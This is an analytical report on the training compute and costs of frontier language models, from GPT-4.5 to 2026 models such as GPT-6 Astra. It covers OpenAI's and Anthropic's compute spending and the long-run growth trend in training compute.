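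### Two estimates of GPT-4.5's compute

Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Its evidence for the cluster is satellite imagery of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate. It thinks training began in May 2024 and ended in September, and it estimates a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

The table shows what those ranges imply. The middle column uses geometric means. The outer columns combine all the low values or all the high ones, so the true total probably lies well within those extremes.

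| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Chip-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Training compute at 40% utilization | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Rental cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |

Yet Epoch AI's list of large models gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's total. Epoch rates the figure low-precision and groups it with estimates inferred from benchmark scores. If that total is right, even the smallest cluster in the table, running for the shortest time, would have averaged only 21 percent utilization. The middle case would have averaged 10 percent, far below what other developers have reported for large pre-training runs.

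The hardware estimate has better support. OpenAI's goal was ten times GPT-4's compute, or 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the middle column. Epoch AI says it has more evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the FLOP. Its list entry for Claude Opus 4 also describes both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 as "next-generation" models, although the same list puts Grok 3's total at seven times GPT-4.5's.

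The benchmark method was also used outside its tested range. The largest model in Epoch AI's accuracy test was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The result also depends on the choice of reference models. Epoch AI used only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, so a given score implies relatively little compute. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, used only eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and extended their trend to ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5's scores were on the extended line or above it, which is about what a run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP should produce by Llama 3's standard.

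A total nearer 10^26 is still possible, since running across several clusters may have lowered utilization, especially early on. The Interconnects post *GPT-4.5* guesses that the model has about 600 billion active parameters and used twice GPT-4's training data. With the leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4, the parameter formula gives 6 × 600 billion × 26 trillion = 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The post also expected a tenfold increase over GPT-4, which isn't quite consistent with its other guesses, and it warns that its guesses have large error bars.

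### Price and reception

OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, which was 2.5 times the launch price of GPT-4. It was also 30 times the input price and 15 times the output price of GPT-4o, the smaller model most customers were using by then. In its announcement, OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "very large and compute-intensive" and would not promise to keep offering it to developers. About six weeks later, the company announced that it would withdraw the model.

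OpenAI's own test results show why customers hesitated. GPT-4.5 answers directly, whereas o3-mini, a small and much cheaper model, reasons at length first.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
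| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test in the table, by a wide margin in science and mathematics. It also answered 62.5 percent of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly, compared with 38.2 percent for GPT-4o. But it scored far below o3-mini in mathematics and on one of the two programming tests, and o3-mini cost about a fiftieth as much to use.

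OpenAI emphasised qualities that are harder to measure, such as better writing and a feel for what users want. Its testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57 to 63 percent of comparisons. But Interconnects reported that most people chose GPT-4o when Karpathy ran public polls on samples of the two models' writing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and had considered this a disaster.

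Timing made the comparison less favorable to GPT-4.5. If training ended in September 2024, the release came five months later, and in that time reasoning models had changed what customers expected. GPT-4.5 was a large improvement over the original GPT-4 of 2023, but smaller models had already given customers much of that improvement.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute

Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found a better use for its chips. If OpenAI had kept to its convention of increasing training compute a hundredfold with each full GPT generation, GPT-5 would have needed about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

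Around September 2024, developers learned how to scale up the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now costs $20 million and $2 million, about a ninth as much in total. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

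This explains how a smaller model could outperform GPT-4.5, but OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 and perhaps got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and chips to do so. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of trial and error, and every trial involves running the model through many long tasks, which is slower and more expensive with a big model. Suitable training problems also take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered. OpenAI could also have got a small model by training a large one and then distilling it, which means training a small model on the large one's outputs.

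Epoch AI's argument contains no FLOP figure for GPT-5, but its other estimates allow a rough one. SemiAnalysis believes GPT-5 still used a base model from the GPT-4o era, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, a Chinese news report from August 2026. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-5's base model took the same amount, and post-training at most doubled the total, GPT-5 took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

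That whole range lies below the hardware-based range for GPT-4.5, which starts at 1.2 × 10^26. But it includes 6.4 × 10^25, the figure for GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's list. If that figure were right, it would be unclear which of the two runs was larger.

Training a small model can also take a lot of compute if the developer uses enough text. If GPT-5 had 100 billion active parameters, it would have needed about 430 trillion training tokens, 28 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, to reach 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Training on that much text seems unlikely, though repeated and synthetic text could supply part of it.

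GPT-5's saving in money is less certain than its saving in FLOP, because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. At 10 percent utilization, reinforcement learning would add only 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP even if it took 185 million chip-hours, the middle estimate for all of GPT-4.5's training. GPT-5 could therefore have cost as much to train as GPT-4.5 and still have used fewer FLOP.

Interconnects suggested that OpenAI had been using GPT-4.5 internally to help train other models. If GPT-5 was one of them, its training total leaves out the compute used for GPT-4.5.

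### OpenAI's computing bill for 2024

According to reports in The Information and The New York Times, based on documents OpenAI had shown investors, the company's 2024 compute costs included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for "research compute" spread over several years. Epoch AI assumes that the $1 billion is half of a two-year total, which would mean OpenAI incurred $2 billion in 2024. Adding training brings all research compute to $5 billion, and adding inference brings the full compute bill to $6.8 billion.

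At $2 per chip-hour, $6.8 billion would pay for about 390,000 H100s running all year. You's estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 is plausible, since the fleet was growing.

Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to the final runs of models that OpenAI released or announced up to the end of March 2025. It counted models from about a quarter after the start of the spending period, because models come out some months after they are trained. For GPT-4.5 it used the ranges for chips, days and price. For the other models it estimated FLOP and converted them to dollars. GPT-4o's FLOP range, for instance, converts to $14 million to $70 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilization. The reasoning models added 1 to 30 percent to the compute of their base models.

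All these final runs together cost about $480 million, or 9.6 percent of research compute. Roughly four-fifths of that was GPT-4.5 alone.

The inputs are uncertain, but the result is fairly robust. The investor documents date from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. If OpenAI spread its research compute over four years instead of two, the total would rise to $7 billion and the share would fall to 7 percent. If GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, the top of its range, final runs would still take only about a quarter of the $5 billion. OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked in 2026, show total research and development spending of $7.81 billion for 2024, according to Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*. That is enough to cover $5 billion of compute, with $2.8 billion left for salaries and everything else.

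The other 90 percent went to experiments, unreleased models and, according to Denain and Wu, generating synthetic data. The GPT-4.5 team made several very large trial runs to reduce the risk that the final training run would fail.

With proportions like these, a smaller final run has little effect on the total. If GPT-5's final run had cost $100 million, compared with $390 million for GPT-4.5's, OpenAI would have saved $290 million, while its spending on research compute was on course to rise by $4 billion. The experiments also helped make a smaller final run possible, because companies use them to find methods that need less compute. Much of the work in any given year is for later models.

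The $9 billion projection for 2025 was probably close. According to TechSpot, the leaked accounts show that $10.59 billion of that year's research and development spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing.

### Had scaling ended?

According to headlines in late 2024, larger pre-training runs no longer improved models enough to justify their cost. GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this. Lockwood called it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", and Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported that pre-training had begun to offer diminishing returns. GPT-5 followed with a smaller training run, and in *GPT-5*, Wildeford judged it an incremental step based on its test results.

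OpenAI's own staff supplied the best technical argument for a limit. One of them said in the recorded discussion that compute had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, but that some kinds of data had become the constraint from GPT-4.5 on. More chips help less when there is little good text left to train on. A participant in the same discussion expected a series of modest gains in data efficiency, of 10 or 20 percent each, and saw no reason to predict that they would stop.

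In The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, instead presents the model as an answer to critics who doubted that larger models would bring further progress. The comparison with Llama 3 supports him, since GPT-4.5 scored about as well as expected from its compute. The comparison is imperfect, though, because GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training than the Llama models, which may account for some of its score.

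Much of the quarrel arose because some people were asking whether a larger pre-training run still produces a better model, while others were asking whether it was the best use of scarce chips in 2025. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's chief research officer before Chen, insisted in a post on X that pre-training wasn't dead. Axios also quoted him as saying that it wasn't "the optimal place to spend compute in 2025", because the reasoning model o1 was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems. The evidence from 2025 is consistent with both statements.

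A shortage of chips made a larger run harder to justify. Josh You estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of OpenAI's 500,000 chips, and thought it would be "pretty irresponsible". At 40 percent utilization, 200,000 H100s would need almost five months. Transformer cites an estimate that 44 percent of OpenAI's compute went to inference, which would have left about 280,000 chips for all research. One run would have tied up more than two-thirds of them.

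Those who expected larger runs to return argued that reasoning training could not keep producing gains for so little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were able to increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that begins at 1 percent of pre-training compute matches it in eight months, and each further increase then takes as much compute as enlarging the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but warned that shortages of good text or of suitable problems for reinforcement learning might prevent this.

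tmychow added an argument from the cost of serving customers. A model that reasons at length generates many tokens for every answer, and the company pays for them each time. A larger model that needs less reasoning can eventually be cheaper to run. Reinforcement learning also has to cover each field separately, whereas more pre-training tends to help in all of them.

The pause in pre-training did not slow overall progress. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. This is evidence against the broader claim that AI progress was stalling, but it also shows that companies could make rapid progress without a much larger pre-training run.

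### Larger runs return in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described it as its largest training run so far. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company pre-trained it on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to 吕's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026). 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026) identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the next run might use 400,000.

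Each of these chips is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 of them would match the middle estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute in 30 days and the highest estimate in 65 days. Epoch AI's prediction that OpenAI would return to larger runs was therefore right. Josh You had also predicted that no pre-training run would reach 10^27 FLOP before 2027. The same chips would take 116 days to reach that level, but OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted, so it is unclear whether this prediction held.

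The 2025 pause now looks temporary, and it may have been partly specific to OpenAI. SemiAnalysis told clients in July 2026 that OpenAI had overcome its pre-training problems and was working on a much larger model, code-named Doug.

GPT-6's results can't show how much of its improvement came from pre-training, because OpenAI also changed its post-training. But GPT-6 completed many tasks in OpenAI's evaluations with less written reasoning than its predecessor, which fits tmychow's argument about larger models.

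## Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, 2026: training budgets of many billions

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI spent on computing in all of 2024. The figure is public because Anthropic is selling shares. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and had amended it three times by 17 November.

The prospectus covers a whole company's computing, including experiments and customers' requests as well as final training runs. Nobody has documented a single run that cost more than $1 billion to carry out. The multi-billion-dollar training figures of 2026 are yearly budgets, and outsiders can only guess how much went to any one model.

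### Anthropic's computing bill

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | |
| 2024 | about $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| 2026 | $18.8 billion in nine months | about $50 billion planned |

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* provides the 2023 figure for Anthropic. The 2024 figure is approximate and comes from earlier reporting, and the 2025 figure is based on numbers that The Information obtained. Only the 2026 figure comes from a company disclosure. Anthropic spent as much in 2025 as OpenAI did in 2024, so it was about a year behind.

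For the first half of 2026 the prospectus gives $8.945 billion, against $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter and $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Subtracting one period from another fills in most of the quarters:

| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
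|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | about $2.4 billion | about $1.9 billion | $0.80 |
| Q1 2026 | about $3.3 billion | about $4.7 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | $1.72 |

The row for the last quarter of 2025 mixes sources, since its figures are reported yearly totals minus disclosed figures. They still fall between those in the rows before and after, which suggests that the reported $6.8 billion for 2025 is about right.

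At $2 per chip-hour, $9.9 billion would rent 2.2 million H100s for a full quarter, about eleven times as many chips as Colossus had when xAI trained Grok 4. This is only a guide to scale, because Anthropic also uses chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, and it paid very different prices for different parts of its supply.

Some of the third-quarter jump in compute spending came from higher prices. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5 billion of the $9.9 billion went on compute that Anthropic bought under short-term commitments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic told investors this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Anthropic could accept the higher price because customers were waiting for the capacity.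 The growth in spending therefore overstates the growth in computation. If short-term compute cost, say, 50 percent more, the same capacity at long-term prices would have cost $8.2 billion.

The extra cost contributed to an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the previous quarter. Without $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' charitable donations, Anthropic would have made a profit even at the higher price of compute.

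A much larger number from the prospectus, $895.4 billion, appeared in many headlines. It is the total of Anthropic's spending commitments for future years, mostly for compute and infrastructure. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes contracts that last from one to 20 years. According to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, Anthropic expects to pay about $45.8 billion under its longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors also counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that include termination rights or depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals.

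The share sale would cover only a small part of this. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion for the company before fees. The proceeds would pay for about a year and a half of computing at the third-quarter rate. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that lenders are financing much of the new capacity, with Google and Broadcom guaranteeing part of the debt.

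### xAI as Anthropic's supplier

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is a new supplier to Anthropic and also a competitor, because it now owns xAI and its clusters. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from SpaceX's share-offering documents that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for access to SpaceX's AI supercomputers.

Anthropic signed further deals with SpaceX up to October. Cape Fear Advisors put the total at about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Forlini puts the maximum at $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic may never pay that much, because either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for the first and March 2027 for the second.

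The rent helps SpaceX pay for clusters whose cost xAI's own training runs only partly cover. However, xAI cannot train its own models on chips it has leased to Anthropic.

xAI's spending is hard to compare with the other two companies'. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent nearly all of it, so a quarter's computing appears in their accounts as a bill for that quarter. xAI buys chips, so the expense reaches its accounts gradually as depreciation.

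### Research compute and inference

Epoch AI estimates how Anthropic's 2025 compute spending was divided between research and inference. It counts the $4.1 billion that The Information reported for training models as research compute. It calculates inference spending from Anthropic's expected revenue of $4.5 billion and expected gross margin of 40 percent, which leave 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion, as the cost of providing the service. On these figures, research accounted for 60 percent of compute spending.

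Epoch AI calls the split "somewhat speculative". The figures were projections from December 2025, and the cost of providing a service can include things other than chips, such as customer support. The quarterly figures support the $6.8 billion total but don't show how it is divided.

Research took a larger share at OpenAI in 2024, about 74 percent. Over parts of 2025, it took 79 percent at MiniMax and 95 percent at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. These two had little revenue and few customers, so they needed few chips to serve them.

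Anthropic's 2026 expense line combines inference and research computing. Inference must have taken a smaller share of revenue than in 2025, because at that year's rate of 60 cents per dollar it would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter, more than the whole computing bill. Assuming it took 20 to 40 cents of each dollar, inference cost between $3.4 billion and $6.8 billion, leaving between $3.1 billion and $6.5 billion for research. Even the low end of that research estimate is three-quarters of what Anthropic spent on research compute in all of 2025.

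In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how they allocate their compute, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute and AI-driven research about 12 percent in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

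Six percent of the range above would be roughly $190 million to $390 million a quarter, and 12 percent would be $370 million to $780 million. Both estimates rest on a single week, which is weak evidence. The percentages would have been lower if a large training run was in progress that week and higher if the week fell between runs. The two categories may also overlap, since an AI agent can do safety research.

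The percentages do not include a separate figure for final training runs, which is needed to estimate a single model's cost. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor and verify such measurements. It expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow frontier development. It has also discussed reserving compute for safety work or capping the share that AI agents can use.

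Researchers disagree about how much this research compute contributes to progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI itself caused 80 percent of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's share is below half after accounting for the growth in research compute.

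Tadepalli reasons that researchers need both ideas and the chips to test them. He models software progress as proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. Doubling only the labour speeds up progress by 46 percent, doubling only the compute speeds it up by 37 percent, and doubling both doubles the pace. So if AI tools let researchers produce more ideas, their company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them, and some of the resulting progress comes from the compute.

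The disagreement is partly about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is an indirect cause of that progress too. The distinction still matters for policy because governments can restrict compute. Tadepalli sees his result as a reason for rules that limit research compute.

### OpenAI's plan for $50 billion

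OpenAI's compute bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion, 2.4 times its 2024 bill. This is consistent with the company's leaked audited accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's total costs for the year at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. The leaked accounts also show that $10.59 billion of the payments to Microsoft were recorded as research and development. If all of that was compute, research took about 65 percent of the $16.3 billion, leaving $5.7 billion for inference and other uses.

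The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres, which Epoch AI puts at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, provides a rough check on this estimate. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including servers and cooling, that would run about 1.3 million chips. OpenAI had started the year with around 500,000, so the average was perhaps 900,000, and at $2 per chip-hour those would cost $15.8 billion for the year. The close agreement with the earlier estimate is partly luck, because much of the fleet consisted of newer chips that draw more power and cost more per hour. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses Nvidia's sales mix to allow for that. But the check does rule out a bill several times larger or smaller.

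Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the 2025 total. This is planned spending, and nobody has published a quarterly account of how much OpenAI has actually spent. Brockman did not divide the sum between research and inference in his testimony.

Anthropic has already spent more in 2026 than it planned early in the year. In April, Anthropic and OpenAI expected to spend a combined total of nearly $65 billion in 2026 to train and run their models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Kim (2026). If OpenAI's share was $50 billion, Anthropic's was nearly $15 billion, but Anthropic had spent $18.8 billion by the end of September. If its fourth-quarter spending only matches the third quarter's, its total for the year would be $28.7 billion.

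OpenAI would spend about $3.1 billion on final training runs in 2026 if it spent its planned $50 billion, put 65 percent of that into research as in 2025, and put 9.6 percent of research spending into final runs as in 2024. GPT-4.5 accounted for roughly four-fifths of the 2024 spending on final runs, and a similar share in 2026 would mean a single run costing about $2.5 billion. These estimates are uncertain because the $50 billion is only a plan, both percentages come from earlier years, and the 9.6 percent depended heavily on GPT-4.5.

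### Which runs could have cost more than $1 billion

At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion buys 500 million H100-hours. At 40 percent utilization these perform

500 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s = 7 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 1.4 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. Newer chips usually do more computation per dollar, so a billion-dollar run on them would be larger.

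The next table lists the training runs most likely to have cost that much. Figures marked "disclosed" came from the developer or its staff, those marked "reported" came from the press or another company, and those marked "estimated" were calculated by outsiders.

| Model | What is known about the run | Cost of the run | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days (estimated) | $130 million to $1.2 billion (estimated) | Only if chips, days and price were all near the top |
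| Grok 4 | 200,000-chip cluster (disclosed), 246 million chip-hours (estimated) | $490 million (estimated) | Probably not |
| GPT-6 Astra | More than 100,000 chips (disclosed), Grace Blackwell type (reported) | No published figure | Possible |
| Claude Mythos | No public figure for chips or FLOP | No published figure | Possible |
| Gemini 4 | No public figure for chips or FLOP | No published figure | Unknown |
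| xAI's model on Colossus 2 | 10 trillion parameters (reported) | No published figure | Unknown |

Of the four 2026 models, GPT-6 Astra has the best evidence, but the length of its training run and the price of a chip-hour are unknown. A Grace Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so it would rent for $5 an hour if the cost per operation were the same. If the newer chip is better value, the price might be nearer $3. At those prices, 100,000 chips cost $7.2 million to $12 million a day, and pre-training would have to last 83 to 139 days to reach $1 billion. Pre-training runs of about three months are common, so GPT-6 Astra may well have come close to $1 billion, or passed it once post-training is included. If pre-training took only 50 days, it cost $360 million to $600 million.

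The only constraint on estimates of the training cost of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models in 2026, is the company's budget. Anthropic spent about $7.8 billion on compute in the nine months to March 2026. If 60 percent of that went to research, as in 2025, research compute cost $4.7 billion. A billion-dollar training run in that period would have taken 21 percent of the research spending, more than twice the share that all of OpenAI's final runs took in 2024. That would be a large share for one model, though MiniMax's final runs took 22.6 percent of its research compute.

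The constraint loosened quickly. Anthropic's compute for the second and third quarters of 2026 came to more than $15 billion, and a billion-dollar run would have been 6 or 7 percent of that. Any later version of Mythos that Anthropic pre-trained from scratch over the summer could easily have cost $1 billion. But developers often improve a model through further post-training alone, and it is impossible to tell from a new version number whether the model was pre-trained again.

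For Gemini 4, there is not even a training budget to divide among models. Google owns an enormous number of chips and uses many of them for search, advertising and cloud customers, so its total spending is a poor guide to the cost of any one model. Google also makes its own TPUs, and the cost estimate for Gemini Ultra depended heavily on the price assigned to them.

The reports about xAI concern a 10-trillion-parameter model on Colossus 2, the successor to the Memphis cluster. Ten trillion parameters sounds like a record, but the number reveals little about cost until one knows how many of them the model uses for each token. Take 30 trillion training tokens, about twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. If xAI's model were as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, which uses 5.5 percent of its parameters for each token, the formula would give

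6 × 550 billion × 30 trillion = 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP

This is a fifth of Grok 4's estimated total and would cost about $140 million at H100 prices. A dense model of the same size would need 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP and cost about $2.5 billion. Nearly all very large models are sparse, so the true figure is probably much closer to the lower estimate, unless xAI trains on far more text or adds a lot of reinforcement learning.

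### Amodei's forecast of $1 billion and $10 billion models

According to BOND, Dario Amodei said in mid-2024 that training a model then cost $100 million, that models already in training cost "more like a billion", and that training of $10 billion models "could start sometime in 2025".

The first number matches what Altman had said about GPT-4. GPT-4.5 is the only known run that could fit the second, though only the top of its estimated cost range reaches $1 billion. Buying the chips, however, would have cost $1.4 billion to $3.5 billion at the price xAI paid for Colossus, which was $35,000 per chip including servers and networking. If Amodei meant the money a company needed to train the model, he was right about 2024.

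The accuracy of Amodei's $10 billion forecast also depends on whether it is compared with the cost of a training run or the price of the cluster. Grok 4, the most expensive known run of 2025, cost about a twentieth of that amount, but its cluster cost $7 billion, which is fairly close.

Anthropic could not have paid for a $10 billion run in 2025, when its entire computing bill was $6.8 billion. Even in the first nine months of 2026, such a run would have taken more than half of its compute spending, and it also had to serve customers' requests. OpenAI's 2026 budget is large enough in principle. But at $3 to $5 per chip-hour, running 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips would take more than two years to cost $10 billion, so GPT-6 Astra's pre-training cannot have cost close to that much unless OpenAI used several times as many chips as it has indicated.

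Amodei said "could", and he was speaking before reasoning models gave companies a cheaper way to improve performance. OpenAI did spend $10 billion in 2025, but that was on research compute for the whole year.

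## The growth trend, what drives it and how forecasts of it fared

From GPT-2 in 2019 to Grok 4 in 2025, the training compute of the largest known language models rose about 260,000-fold. The table lists the main runs in order and gives their rental cost, the cost measure available for most of them.

| Model | Date | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) | Rental cost | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
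| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 32 TPU v3 devices | 0.9 to 1.9 × 10^21 | $43,000 | Weak: length of run and passes through the data unknown |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | V100s, number unknown | 3.15 × 10^23 | $4.6 million | Good for compute: parameters and tokens published |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 25,000 A100s | 2.1 × 10^25 | $60 million | Fair: leaks that agree with one another |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 57,000 TPU v4s | 5 × 10^25 | $30 million (amortized) | Weak: benchmark scores and guesses about hardware |
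| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 3.8 × 10^25 | $62 million | Very good: inputs to both counting methods published |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | about 20,000 H100s | 3.0 × 10^25 | $42 million | Fair: company statements |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.6 million | Good: published, but the token count rests on trust |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 100,000 H100s | 2.8 to 4.6 × 10^26 | $400 million | Fair: reported chip-hours and a comparison with Grok-2 |
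| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 40,000 to 100,000 H100s | 0.6 to 5.6 × 10^26 | $130 million to $1.2 billion | Weak: satellite images and benchmark scores |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | cluster of 200,000 | about 5 × 10^26 | $490 million | Weak: vague statements about scaling up from Grok 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | unknown | 10^25 to 10^26 | unknown | Weak: inferred from an earlier model |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | more than 100,000 Grace Blackwells | unknown | unknown | Chip count only |

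The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. Training compute grew about 7-fold a year from GPT-2 to Grok 4, but 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, because the later start excludes OpenAI's 160-fold jump between GPT-2 and GPT-3. A trend fitted to many models depends less on any one of them.

### Five times a year since 2020

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times. The sample consists of language models that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they were released, so many of them never held the record. An earlier version of this estimate, in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, used 42 models and found growth of 4.8 times a year, with an interval of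 4.1 to 5.6. The growth rate comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithm of compute against release date, and that line accounted for 91 percent of the variation.

In a May 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that training compute for the ten largest AI models of any kind grew 6.9 times a year from 2010 to mid-2020, but only 4.2 times a year after 2018. Language models at first used far less compute than game-playing and other systems. They caught up around the time of GPT-3, and their growth then slowed to about 5 times a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early developers could scale up quickly because their experiments were small relative to existing hardware, but that beyond roughly 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters. The estimated growth rate also depends on which models the analyst leaves out. Epoch AI excluded two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system,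 because they used an unusual amount of compute for their time. Including them lowers the rate after 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year.

The interval of 4 to 6 reflects the scatter among models, but not any error that all the recent estimates share. Only a large shared error would change the growth rate much. If every estimate for the newest models were three times too high and the older ones were right, five years of apparent growth at 5 times a year would actually have been 4 times a year. The trend up to early 2025 is therefore fairly reliable, even though the largest developers had stopped publishing their figures.

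Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited beyond early 2025, so for 2026, growth of 5 times a year is closer to an assumption than a measurement.

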